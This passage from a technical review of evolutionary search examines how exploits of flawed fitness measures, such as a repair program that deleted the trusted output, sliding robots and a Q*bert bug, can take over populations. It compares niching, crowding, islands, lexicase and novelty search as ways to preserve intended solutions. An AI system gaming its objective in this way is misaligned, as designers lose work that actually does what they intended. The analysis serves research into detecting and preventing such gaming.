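Weimer gives a shorter version, in which GenProg's repair deleted the trusted output and printed nothing. The test may then have compared a missing file with an empty output, in which case programs that still printed something might have failed. The claim that every peer got a perfect score therefore rests on the account by Lehman and colleagues. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer are among its co-authors, so it has the support of people who worked on the system.

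### Did the exploits outscore the intended solutions?

The four cases in the first section depend partly on whether the exploit or the intended solution scores higher. For several of these exploits, the published accounts show at least partly which one does.

| Exploit | Score compared with the intended solution | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd rock layouts | Higher | The true layout had a worse semblance score |
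| Krcah's falling poles | Higher than the jumpers found | Almost a tenfold improvement |
| Aircraft braking | Higher | A real landing cannot have zero force |
| Q\*bert bug | Higher than earlier play | Nearly a million, against about 24,000 |
| Empty list from the sorting program | Equal | A correct program also passes every test |
| Sims's falling creatures | Unknown | No scores for walkers in the same test |
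| Cheney's vibrating robots | Unknown | No scores for other ways of moving |

The seismic case is the clearest because the researchers could score the right answer directly. As with the sliding robot, exploring more under the same measure would not have solved their problem.

The sorting program doesn't fit either row of the earlier table because the exploit and a correct program get the same score, so selection doesn't favor either one. GenProg counts a run as successful once any candidate passes all the tests, so the outcome depends on which one appears first. A program that returns nothing may take fewer changes than a correct repair, and if it appears first, it can end the search without spreading through the population.

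The classification's other criterion is whether a behaviour descriptor separates the exploit from the intended solution. Most of these accounts mention no descriptor, so the answer depends on which one a designer might have chosen. For example, body height would separate Krcah's poles from the small jumpers, but the height of the lowest block might not.

One experiment did have a descriptor. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a method described in a later section that keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to different places on a table. When they disabled the gripper, they expected the arm to be able only to push the box, but the search found movements that hit the box so as to force the gripper open and hold the box firmly. If the descriptor records only where the box ends up, pushing and gripping count as the same behaviour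 whenever they move the box to the same place. It's debatable whether this was an exploit, since the arm did move the box, but it defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper.

### What the anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that exploits occur in many kinds of evolutionary search, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody counted the searches that ran without one. Some of the 32 anecdotes are not about exploits. One of the collection's four groups contains valid solutions that surprised the researchers, and another contains parallels with biology.

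The collection probably overrepresents exploits with unusually high scores. Feldt became suspicious because the landings were nearly perfect, and Krcah's poles stood out because of their high scores. An exploit that traps the search at a low score may look like an ordinary failed run, and one with a believable score may pass for a success. The collection could therefore overstate how often exploits outscore the intended solution. It also understates the total number of exploits, since many researchers fix an exploit and never report it.

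A suspicious result can also be valid. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for a signal-routing task that seemed too small to work. They expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but the rules gave the right answer in every possible case. The rules relied partly on the order in which the software evaluated them.

Accounts of another Q\*bert strategy differ. The player repeatedly jumped off the platforms to lure an enemy to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one, which would make the strategy odd but legitimate. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later attributed the strategy to a known bug that failed to count the lost life.

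The evidence on takeover is weaker still. None of the accounts in the collection reports how many individuals inherited an exploit in each generation, or how diverse the population was before and after it appeared. Ofria saw copying rates rise across a population, and the deleted files affected all the program's peers, but neither observation shows that one lineage replaced the others. Krcah's results describe "some" individuals, and most of the other accounts describe only the behaviour that evolved.

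Sims observed that interbreeding populations often became nearly uniform, but this was a general remark, not a measurement of the cheats' effect. Separate runs could reach completely different solutions, so he ran many of them. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents creatures from many independent simulations, with some of the cheats as outtakes. Because the simulations were independent, an exploit that filled one population could not have displaced a good walker in another.

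Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprising results, but such a survey would depend on what people noticed and remembered. To measure how an exploit takes over a population, researchers would need to save populations with their ancestry records and score them again after fixing the evaluator.

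## Niching: limiting who competes with whom

On the grids described earlier, a sliding robot could replace only robots in adjacent cells, regardless of how those robots moved. Niching methods also restrict competition, but most do so by similarity, so a slider competes mainly with other sliders and a walker with other walkers. If this works, an exploit can fill its own niche without removing the lineages in the others.

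*Seeking Multiple Solutions* (Li, Epitropakis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes niching from diversity in general. A population of random candidates is very diverse, but the candidates are all poor. A niching method has to keep groups of candidates apart while each group improves toward its own best solution.

### Four algorithms

Fitness sharing treats the score as a resource that similar candidates divide among themselves. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, give the usual formula. If f(x) is the score of candidate x, then

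shared score of x = f(x) / (sum of sh(x, y) over every y in the population)

sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − (d(x, y)/σ)^α)

Here d is the distance between two candidates, and σ is the distance beyond which they no longer affect each other. The constant α sets the shape of the curve and is usually 1. The sum includes x itself, which contributes 1, so a candidate with no similar neighbours keeps its full score. If twenty identical robots each slide forty metres, each has a shared score of two metres, while a lone walker that covers ten metres keeps all ten. The walker is five times as likely to breed as any one slider.

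Deterministic crowding needs no σ. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks two parents at random and produces two offspring. It pairs each offspring with a different parent so that the total distance within the pairs is as small as possible, and an offspring replaces its paired parent only if it scores higher. Without crossover, each offspring competes only with its single parent, so a population of a hundred robots forms a hundred separate lines of descent.

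Clearing gives the whole resource to the best candidate in each niche. *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) describes the procedure. The algorithm sorts the population by score and declares the best candidate a winner. It then clears the other candidates within a distance σ of the winner by setting their scores to zero, except that a niche may keep up to κ winners. It repeats this with the best remaining uncleared candidate. When the algorithm later deletes the candidate with the lowest score, it deletes a cleared one if any exist.

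In restricted tournament selection, each new offspring competes with the most similar of w population members drawn at random, where w is the window size. The algorithm keeps whichever of the two scores better. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) lets the offspring win ties.

### Two equal peaks

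TwoMax, the function from the first section with one peak at the all-ones string and another at the all-zeros string, is a simple model of an exploit that ties with the intended solution, as the sorting program that returned an empty list did. Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues (2008) compared several diversity mechanisms on such a function in *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*. They showed that a search needs some diversity mechanism to find both peaks efficiently, but that not every mechanism is enough.

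The table gives the main results. The tutorial *Theory and Practice of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Computation* (Sudholt and Squillero, 2025) collects most of them. The population size is µ and the strings have n bits. Each step creates one offspring by mutation, without crossover. The middle column gives the chance that the population finds both peaks in a time of the order of µ n log n.

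| Method | Chance of finding both peaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No niching | Tends to 0 as n grows | µ grows more slowly than n/log n |
| Deterministic crowding | At least 1 − 2^(−µ+1) | µ at most polynomial in n |
| Probabilistic crowding | Exponentially small in n | Any µ |
| Restricted tournaments, small window | At most of the order of µ^w/n | w at least 2, µ at most n/8 |
| Restricted tournaments, large window | At least 1 − 2^(−m+3), where m is the smaller of µ and log n | w at least 2.5 µ ln n; µ grows more slowly than √n/log n |
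| Fitness sharing | 1 | µ at least 3, σ = n/2, distance = difference in number of ones |
| Clearing | 1 | µ at least κn²/4, σ = n/2 |

Suppose there is no niching, n is 100, and the all-zeros string appears first. About 37% of its offspring are exact copies, and each copy replaces one of the worst members. Even a string one flip away from the other peak reaches it in only about one mutation in 270. Unless the population is large, the copies fill it before that happens. A mutation must then flip all 100 bits at once to reach the other peak, which has a probability of 10^(−200).

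In deterministic crowding, the lineages never compete with one another, and by symmetry each is equally likely to end on either peak. The search misses a peak only if all µ lineages end on the same one, which happens with probability 2 × 2^(−µ). The chance of finding both peaks is therefore 50% with two lineages and 99.8% with ten.

**Probabilistic crowding** was meant to protect weaker niches by keeping selection gentle. An offspring y replaces its parent x with probability f(y)/(f(x) + f(y)). If the parent has 60 ones and the offspring has 61, the offspring survives with probability 61/121, or 50.4%. But mutation tends to reduce the number of ones in such a parent. On average, it removes 0.6 ones from a string with 60 ones and 40 zeros and adds only 0.4. Each lineage therefore stays near 50 ones. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that no population size solves this problem, and with n =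 100 none of their runs reached even one peak.

Under probabilistic crowding, an offspring that scores ten billion times as much as its parent replaces it almost every time, so the method could keep an extreme exploit while losing small genuine improvements. Generalised crowding multiplies the lower of the two scores by a factor φ, which makes the better candidate more likely to win. Sudholt and Squillero report that this works as well as deterministic crowding on TwoMax if φ is below a small constant divided by n, but takes exponential time if φ shrinks appreciably more slowly than 1/n.

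**Restricted tournaments.** If the window contains the offspring's parent, or an equally close string, the offspring cannot replace a string on the other hill. With a window size w of 2.5 µ ln n, the chance that the window misses the parent is at most n^(−2.5), so the method behaves almost like deterministic crowding. A small window often contains only strings from the other hill, and the offspring then competes with the nearest of those. For 32 strings of 100 bits, the formula gives a window of 368, but in the experiments a window of eight was enough to find both peaks.

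Under fitness sharing, the population usually climbs one hill first. Once several strings are near the top, crowding lowers their shared scores, which gives strings farther away an advantage. Suppose n is 100 and the population has two copies of the all-zeros string, one string with 20 ones and one with 21. The string with 21 ones has a lower raw score than the string with 20 (79 against 80) but a slightly higher shared score (25.159 against 25.157), so the algorithm removes the string with 20 ones. Repeated steps like this move the outermost string down the hill, across the middle and up the other side.

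Oliveto and colleagues found that a search with a population of only two ends with both members on the same peak more than half of the time, which is worse than deterministic crowding. Producing many offspring at once can also cause the algorithm to delete an entire successful group, because the group has so many offspring that the shared scores of all its members fall together. In their experiments, the search succeeded when the number of offspring per generation was below half the population size, and almost always failed when it was at least the population size.

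**Clearing.** Winners stay at the first peak. The cleared strings all score zero, so selection doesn't favor any of them, and they drift at random until one gets more than n/2 flips away and starts a new niche. The winner's offspring stay near it and slow this drift, so the proof requires a large population, which is 2,500 strings for 100 bits and one winner per niche. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt also proved that populations much smaller than n fail, because the winner's offspring keep replacing strings that have begun to drift away.

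These results don't show how the methods would rank on other problems. Sudholt and Squillero point to a similar analysis of a function called Balance, where the mechanism that did worst of five on TwoMax did best, and the one that did best on TwoMax did poorly.

### When the exploit scores higher

TwoMax has two equal peaks, but many exploits score higher than the intended solution. Fitness sharing divides the population between an exploit and the intended solution according to the ratio of their scores.

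Suppose a population of 100 contains only sliders and walkers, the two groups are farther apart than σ, and all members of a group are identical. If there are k sliders, each with raw score f, then each has a shared score of f/k, and the group's total is k × f/k = f. A group's total therefore equals one member's raw score, regardless of the group's size. Under proportional selection, each group's expected number of places in the next generation depends only on these totals. If the exploit's raw score is r times the intended solution's, its expected number of places is 100 × r/(r + 1).

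| Exploit's score relative to the intended solution | Places for the exploit | Places for the intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52 | 48 |
| 4 times | 80 | 20 |
| 10 times | 91 | 9 |
| 10^10 times | 100 | 0 |

*Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) uses this proportional split as the ideal when measuring niching methods. Sharing helps a great deal when the exploit's advantage is small. With a 10% advantage, the exploit would eventually take over the whole population under ordinary proportional selection, but sharing leaves 48 walkers.

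With an expected nine places, the walkers are also fairly safe. If the algorithm draws each place independently, the chance that they get none is (10/11)^100, so they would disappear about once in 14,000 generations. When the exploit scores a hundred times as much, the walkers' expected number of places falls to only one, and they have a 37% chance of disappearing in each generation. More even sampling helps a little. Sareni and Krähenbühl got the most stable niches with stochastic universal sampling, which gives a group at least nine places if its expected number is nine. It cannot help a group whose expected number is a hundred-millionth.

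Sharing has trouble distinguishing a good peak from a slightly better one, so a common remedy deliberately increases the ratio between their scores by raising the scores to a power before sharing them. With a power of 15, which researchers used on one hard test problem, a 10% advantage becomes a factor of about 4.2, and the exploit gets 81 places instead of 52. An exploit that scores twice as much gets essentially every place. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that strong scaling can let "super-individuals" dominate and make the search converge too early.

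Deterministic crowding is much less sensitive to the ratio because an offspring can replace only its own parent, and does so if it scores higher by any margin. Without crossover, even an exploit that scores 10^10 times as much as everything else stays in the lineage where it arose, and other lineages must find it themselves. If one mutation in 10,000 turns a robot into a slider, and each lineage produces one offspring per generation, half of the lineages will have switched after about 6,900 generations. Under ordinary tournaments of two, a single slider would fill all 100 places in about nine generations. Crowding therefore protects the walkers for a long time if the exploit is hard to find, but does little if every lineage finds it early.

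Crossover weakens this separation. The offspring of a slider and a walker may inherit the vibrating feet from the slider and nearly everything else from the walker. It then resembles the walker most, so it competes with the walker and replaces it. Sareni and Krähenbühl saw a related problem in a test with five peaks, using crossover without mutation. Deterministic crowding found all five peaks within a few generations, but offspring from neighboring niches kept replacing candidates at the edge of a niche, and by generation 200 the third peak had no candidates left.

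Restricted tournaments also use only the order of the scores, but their protection depends on the size of the window. For example, a population of 100 robots might start with one slider. If sliders always produce sliders and resemble one another more than they resemble other robots, a slider's offspring replaces another kind of robot only when the window contains no sliders. With a window of two, sliders fill the population after about 17,000 offspring on average. With a window of ten, they fill half of it after roughly 13,000 offspring, but filling the rest would take about 10^20. These numbers are the same whether the slide is one metre longer than the walk or a billion metres.

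Clearing chooses winners by comparing scores only within each niche, so the best slider and the best walker both stay in the population if it has room for all the winners. If there are more niches than places, the lowest-scoring winners are removed first. Even if the walker survives, it will rarely reproduce if the algorithm picks parents in proportion to their cleared scores, because a slider with 10^10 times its score will produce almost all the offspring. Choosing parents uniformly at random, as in the TwoMax analyses, avoids this.

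### Landscapes with many peaks

*Empirical Analysis of Diversity-preserving Mechanisms on Example Landscapes for Multimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) tested nine versions of the algorithm on less symmetrical problems. One had no diversity mechanism, two banned duplicates, two used fitness sharing, and the other four each used clearing, restricted tournaments or one of the two kinds of crowding. The candidates were strings of 100 bits, and each landscape had between 2 and 64 peaks at random positions. A string's score depended on how close it was to a peak. Each version had a population of 100 and ran on 100 landscapes for each number of peaks.

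When all the peaks had the same height, deterministic crowding, restricted tournaments and clearing usually found every peak on landscapes with up to 16 peaks, and about 80% of them on landscapes with 64. The plain algorithm and the bans on duplicates did poorly, and probabilistic crowding found no peaks. Fitness sharing also did much worse than on TwoMax. The proofs for TwoMax measure distance by the number of ones, but that measure makes no sense when the peaks are at random strings, so here the algorithm had to count differing bits. Strings gathered around several peaks but seemed to repel one another, which kept them from reaching the tops.

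The researchers then gave the peaks heights between 100 and 133. The three best methods found the highest peak on every landscape, but fewer than half of all peaks on landscapes with 16 or more. The plain algorithm found the highest peak on up to 80% of landscapes and rarely found a second peak. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt suggest that the methods drop low peaks when they find better ones. This cannot fully explain the results for deterministic crowding, because its lineages do not compete in these experiments. Higher peaks in these landscapes also attract strings from a larger area, so fewer lineages may have climbed the low ones. An intended solution can therefore be missing even if no exploit displaced it.

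The highest peak was at most a third higher than the lowest, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an exploit has a tenfold advantage. In a part more relevant to recovery after a takeover, the researchers put all 32 members of a population on one of two equal peaks and checked whether the search reached the other. When the peaks were far apart, only clearing reached the second one. Deterministic crowding and restricted tournaments can't cross the valley between the peaks because they never accept an offspring that scores less than the candidate it would replace. If the engineers turn on either of these two methods after sliders have filled the population, it can't bring walkers back, although it can preserve a walker that already exists.

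Sareni and Krähenbühl also found that clearing worked best on a deceptive problem with 32 best solutions and several million inferior peaks. With 100 candidates and 200 generations, clearing kept 14 to 15 of the 32, while fitness sharing without scaling kept none. They add that clearing works this well only if its radius and niche capacity suit the problem.

### Species, islands, ages and test cases

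NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves both the wiring of a neural network and its connection strengths. A new connection often lowers the score until later mutations adjust its strength, so new wiring would normally die out before it became useful. NEAT prevents this by making networks compete mainly within species, which are grouped by how many genes the networks share and how much their shared connections differ in strength.

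In this form of fitness sharing, each species gets offspring in proportion to the average score of its members. If one of two species averages ten times the other's score, it gets 91% of the offspring. A half-formed walker with new wiring gains time to improve, but an extreme exploit elsewhere in the population can still eliminate its species.

Islands remove competition between subpopulations, except when candidates migrate. In a problem Sudholt describes, the search must find a route through a graph that uses every edge exactly once. A simple local search makes a wrong early choice one time in three, and when it does, it needs much longer to finish. With ten separate islands, the chance that they all choose wrongly is 1 in 3^10, or about 1 in 59,000. If migration is too frequent, the first island's choice spreads to all the others before they make their own, and most of the benefit disappears.

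Migration can also rescue islands that get stuck. Sudholt reviews a problem that requires a series of correct choices. A single population almost always fails on it, and so does a set of fully separate islands. When islands exchange migrants, about half of them get stuck at each choice, but the others go on to score higher, and their migrants replace the stuck candidates.

An exploit that outscores the intended solution reverses this process, because the islands with the exploit have the highest scores. Suppose twenty islands form a ring, each sends a copy of its best candidate to both neighbours every fifty generations, and an island accepts any migrant that outscores its own candidates. Tournaments of two fill an island with sliders in fewer than fifty generations. The slider reaches the farthest island at the tenth exchange, up to 500 generations after it first appeared. If every island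 sends migrants to every other, the slider reaches them all at the first exchange. Islands therefore give the engineers time to notice the exploit, and without migration an island would have the exploit only if it found it independently.

Age layers separate old lineages from new ones. In the version Gregory Hornby published in 2006, a candidate's age is the number of generations since its oldest ancestor entered the population as a random candidate. Each layer has an age limit, and candidates compete for places only with others in their layer. A candidate that becomes too old for its layer has to win a place in the next one up, and the algorithm regularly refills the bottom layer with random candidates. Newcomers therefore don't have to compete with lineages that have had thousands of generations to improve. An exploit in the top layer cannot move down, so new lineages keep developing below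 it. They still lose when they reach the top if the exploit scores higher, and they can also find the same exploit themselves.

Lexicase selection removes competition on the total score. It suits problems with many separate tests, such as the test cases for a program. To choose each parent, the algorithm puts the tests in a random order and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first test. It then keeps the best of those on the second test, and so on until one candidate remains or the tests run out. If several remain, it picks one at random.

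Suppose the engineers test their robots on ten kinds of ground, and a division error on one of them gives a certain slider a distance of a billion metres. If they add up the ten distances, the slider wins every tournament. Under lexicase selection, if other robots beat it on the remaining nine, it becomes a parent only when the faulty ground comes first, which happens in a tenth of selections no matter how many copies of the slider there are. But if the bug affects all ten kinds of ground, the slider wins every time. Likewise, a program that cheats its way past every test case survives every round, and then has the same chance of being selected as any correct program.

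### Distance measured on genes

Methods that compare candidates need a way to measure the distance between them, and counting differences between genomes is often the easiest. With this measure, an exploit can occupy more than one niche, because sliders that behave alike can have very different genomes, like the falling robots in the first section.

Fitness sharing treats each genetically distinct kind as a separate niche. If there are g kinds of slider and each scores r times as much as the walker, the sliders together get a share of gr/(gr + 1). Sliders that score four times as much as the walker take 80 of 100 places if they all count as one kind, but about 98 if they count as ten. If they score only 10% more, fifty kinds would still take about 98. Clearing has the same weakness, because each kind of slider has its own winner and these winners can fill all the places.

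Covantes Osuna and Sudholt studied clearing with very small niches on problems where the score depends only on the number of ones in a bit string. They proved that the search time can depend heavily on how distance is measured. If distance is the difference in the number of ones, 100-bit strings fall into 101 niches. A population large enough to hold every niche's winners keeps them all, and the search finds the best solution in polynomial time. If distance is the number of differing bits, every distinct string is its own niche, which gives about 10^30 niches. Clearing then does little more than ban duplicates, and the search takes exponential time.

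A distance based on behaviour would group all the sliders together, but it must also separate them from the walkers. If the engineers compare only compass directions, clearing would set a northbound walker's score to zero because of a northbound slider, and sharing would reduce the walker's score for each slider heading the same way.

The niche size, σ, causes similar trouble. If σ is too large, one niche includes both the exploit and the intended solution, and if it is too small, the exploit occupies many niches. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of σ the major flaw of fitness sharing because it requires knowing how far apart the good solutions are before the search has found them. Deterministic crowding doesn't require this choice because the parent defines the niche, whatever form the exploit takes.

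### Choosing a result from several niches

Niching can keep a walker until the end of the search, but the engineers still have to recognise it. Li and colleagues see practical value in having several solutions because some requirements, such as ease of manufacture, are hard to put into a formula, and a person can weigh them when choosing among good designs. The formula also doesn't account for flaws in the evaluator, but a person who watches a robot vibrate across the floor can usually tell that it isn't walking.

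Niching works only if someone looks at more than the scores. Suppose fitness sharing has left 91 sliders and nine walkers. A program that returns the highest scorer returns a slider, as it would without niching. If the engineers watch the ten best robots, they see ten sliders. Ten robots picked at random would include no walker 37% of the time. If the distance measure had put sliders and walkers in different niches, the engineers could see both by watching two videos, one of the best robot from each niche.

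## Novelty search: rewarding behaviour that has not been seen before

Novelty search ignores the score when selecting which candidates breed, whereas niching methods still use it but limit which candidates compete with each other. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. It selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced. They argue that a fitness function often fails to reward the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution, and that any new behaviour might be one of them. For example, once the search has recorded a few ways for a two-legged robot to fall over, the robot can earn a reward only by behaving differently, which eventually means staying upright.

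### The novelty score

The designers first choose a behaviour descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. The algorithm then compares each new candidate with the current population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in this combined record:

novelty(x) = (dist(x, µ₁) + dist(x, µ₂) + … + dist(x, µₖ)) / k

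Here µ₁ is the candidate whose behaviour is most similar to that of x, µ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. If the novelty of x exceeds a threshold, x joins the archive. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm works as before, with novelty in place of fitness. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. The formula has hardly changed since. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which uses novelty search to create varied test problems for optimisation algorithms, uses the same average and the same kind of threshold.

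The archive stops the search from returning repeatedly to the same behaviours. A population has no record of behaviours that have died out, so without an archive a behaviour could disappear, come back and earn a second reward.

### What an exploit earns

Suppose the descriptor is the distance a robot travels, k is 3 and the archive threshold is 5 metres. The record contains four falling robots, which travelled 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. The table lists the next six robots in order of arrival, with each one's novelty when it arrives.

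| New robot | Three nearest on record | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| First slider, 40 m | 3, 2 and 1 m | 38 |
| Second slider, 40 m | 40, 3 and 2 m | 25 |
| Third slider, 40 m | 40, 40 and 3 m | 12.3 |
| Fourth slider, 40 m | 40, 40 and 40 m | 0 |
| Walker, 10 m | 3, 2 and 1 m | 8 |
| Faster slider, 50 m | 40, 40 and 40 m | 10 |

The fourth slider scores zero for novelty, far below the walker, although fitness-based selection would score it as high as the first slider. The first three sliders exceeded the threshold and joined the archive, so any later robot that slides exactly forty metres will also score zero, even if all the sliders in the population have died out. Fitness sharing also penalises common behaviour, but a slider gets its full score back once the others have gone.

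When k is 15, the reward reaches zero after fifteen copies instead of three. Tournaments of two can produce that many copies in about four generations, after which selection disfavours them. Identical copies of one slider therefore cannot fill a population of a thousand.

The faster slider, however, travels ten metres farther than any robot on record, so it counts as new and outranks the walker. A division error that let robots register any distance would earn even higher novelty scores, because a robot that registered two billion metres would still be extremely novel after another had registered one billion.

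Novelty search does not preserve walkers in the population. After three walkers have covered ten metres, a fourth that does the same earns no reward. Lehman and Stanley point out that someone therefore has to check separately whether each candidate has met the goal.

### Mazes with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. NEAT evolved the neural network that steered the robot. In the fitness runs, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal. In the novelty runs, the descriptor was the robot's final position. In a third set of runs, every robot received a random score. All three sets used populations of 250 and the same NEAT settings. A robot that finished within five units of the goal counted as a solution.

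Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the route to the goal led through places with much lower fitness than the dead ends. The researchers also tried a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
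| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, fitness-based search needed about three times as many evaluations as novelty search (an average of 56,334 versus 18,274). On the hard maze, fitness-based search did no better than random selection, because robots gathered in the dead ends. NEAT's fitness sharing did not prevent this. Novelty search solved the hard maze after an average of 35,109 evaluations in the runs that succeeded.

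The result also holds without NEAT. According to Lehman and Stanley, Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm that started from random networks and had no genetic diversity mechanism. Novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact solutions.

Opening the maze removed nearly all of the advantage. The remaining difference, five successes in a hundred against two, was not statistically significant. In the closed maze, a robot could reach new places only by learning to get round obstacles, but now it could drive out into empty space, where turning slightly to the left was enough to reach somewhere new.

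### Walking

The best gait that novelty search found for the two-legged robot from the first section went about twice as far as the best from fitness-based search. The averages over fifty runs were closer, at 4.04 metres for novelty and 2.88 for fitness. Only three of the fitness runs produced a gait that passed four metres. Novelty search was good at discovering how to step, with four-fifths of its runs finding a rhythmic gait, but many of its robots did not get far.

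This is partly because novelty search does not reward improvements to a gait unless they also make it look different. Lehman and Stanley suggest improving the most promising results with an ordinary fitness function. That could work well if the only problem with the fitness function is that it is deceptive, since this second stage would start close to the intended solution. But if the simulator has the floor bug, a mutation during the second stage could turn the walker into a slider, and its descendants would take over the population as before.

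### How the descriptor affects the search

A more detailed descriptor creates more possible behaviours, but it does not necessarily slow novelty search. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during each run of the hard maze instead of once at the end. The descriptor grew from 2 numbers to 400, and the search still found solutions about as quickly. They suggest that NEAT helps here because it starts with small networks, which can produce only fairly simple behaviour.

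Very coarse descriptors also worked. The researchers divided the maze into a grid and recorded only the square where each robot finished. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 squares to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Runs on the worst grid, which had 16 squares, took about three times as many evaluations as runs with the original descriptor.

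Using fitness itself as the descriptor was much less successful, with 11 solutions in 40 runs, though this was still more than fitness-based selection found (the paper reports three in one place and four in another). All positions at the same distance from the goal have the same fitness, even if they lie on opposite sides of the maze. A robot stuck in a dead end can therefore stop a distant position on the right route from counting as novel. The grid, by contrast, grouped only nearby positions together.

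Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, found a task in which a larger descriptor clearly worsened the results. Five simulated robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one at a time. Fitness depended mainly on how many robots survived, with a small bonus for average energy. Ten of the thirty fitness-based runs got close to the maximum score, but another ten never produced a swarm in which even one robot survived consistently. In some of these failed runs, all the robots stayed almost still to save energy until they ran out. In others, one robot occupied the station and the rest died.

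When the descriptor contained only the number of survivors and their average energy, novelty search consistently evolved swarms in which four or five robots survived. When the researchers added average speed and average distance from the station, the scores fell significantly, because a swarm can vary its speed and position without keeping any robots alive. In almost all the behaviours the search explored, at most one robot survived.

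Extra features did not always make results worse. In an easier task, where robots had to gather in one place, Gomes and colleagues got slightly better results when they combined two descriptors: the robots' average distance from their common centre and the number of separate groups. These are closely related, so the search could not easily change one without changing the other. A short descriptor can also leave out useful information. At the charging station, the short descriptor did not distinguish robots by speed, and one of the most interesting strategies, in which a robot waits almost motionless near the station to save energy, appeared less often.

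Kistemaker and Whiteson, in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, studied how the choice of descriptor affects results, because the reasons for the method's success were poorly understood. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, proposed that designers could use several measures instead of choosing one. They tested five measures of behavioural similarity on a ball-collecting robot and a six-legged walker. Using several in one run improved performance. Switching between them at random worked better than averaging them and required less computation, since the algorithm did not have to compute every measure in every generation.

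For the sliding robot, switching descriptors could help when one descriptor cannot distinguish a slider from a walker and another can. The walker would then earn a novelty reward in at least some generations, though it could still die out while the first descriptor was active.

### Rewarding novelty and fitness together

A search can also reward novelty without ignoring fitness. The simplest way is a weighted sum. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, write it as

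combined score = w × fitness + (1 − w) × novelty

where w lies between 0 and 1. One of the algorithms in *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the two, which is the same as setting w to one half. According to Gomes and colleagues, Cuccu and Gomez found in 2011 that a weighted sum beat both novelty and fitness alone on a deceptive box-pushing task.

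A weighted sum of fitness and novelty offers little protection against a high-scoring exploit. In the worked example, the fourth slider has a fitness of 40 and a novelty of 0, while the walker has a fitness of 10 and a novelty of 8. With equal weights, the slider scores 20 and the walker scores 9. The walker wins only if the weight on fitness, w, is below about 0.21. If the exploit's fitness is 10^10, w must be below one in a billion, and fitness then has almost no influence on any other candidate's score. Rescaling would change these numbers, but the designers would have to choose the scale before they knew how large an exploit's score might be.

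Multi-objective selection treats fitness and novelty as separate goals. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, and selection favours candidates that no other dominates. The fourth slider does not dominate the walker, even with a fitness of 10^10, because the walker is more novel. The faster slider, with a fitness of 50 and a novelty of 10, does dominate the walker because it scores higher on both goals. This method therefore protects the walker only while the fitter exploits are less novel than it is.

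In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Doncieux compared the main ways to encourage behavioural diversity, using three robot tasks and two ways of encoding the controllers. Encouraging diversity substantially improved the search for every task and encoding, and multi-objective methods were the most efficient. They also tried a general-purpose measure based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of symbols differ. It worked at least as well as measures they had designed for each task. A general measure is useful when nobody knows which features matter, although it might also reward differences that are irrelevant to the task.

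The benefit of adding fitness varies. Gomes and colleagues report that in Mouret's 2011 maze experiments, multi-objective selection did only marginally better than novelty alone. (Novelty search with local competition, which the next section covers, compares the fitness of candidates only with that of their neighbours in behaviour.)

Variety does not guarantee good solutions in program search either. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) ran each method up to 100 times on problems that required evolving a program. Novelty search increased behavioural diversity faster than any other method, but lexicase selection consistently found more solutions. A combination of the two also beat novelty search. On one problem, the combination maintained more diverse populations than lexicase selection but found fewer solutions.

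Methods other than novelty search can also solve deceptive mazes. In *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), lexicase selection with many separate objectives outperformed MAP-Elites, a method that explicitly stores different behaviours. The paper attributes this to the diversity that lexicase selection maintains when it has many objectives.

In a 2026 study, Liu and colleagues ran novelty searches on several related tasks at once. Their method pushed the searches toward different regions and passed candidates between tasks when this had proved useful. In tests that included deceptive mazes and simulated robots, it covered more behaviours than separate searches did, and it had further benefits when the objectives were deceptive. However, an exploit that works in several tasks could spread through these exchanges, as it does between islands.

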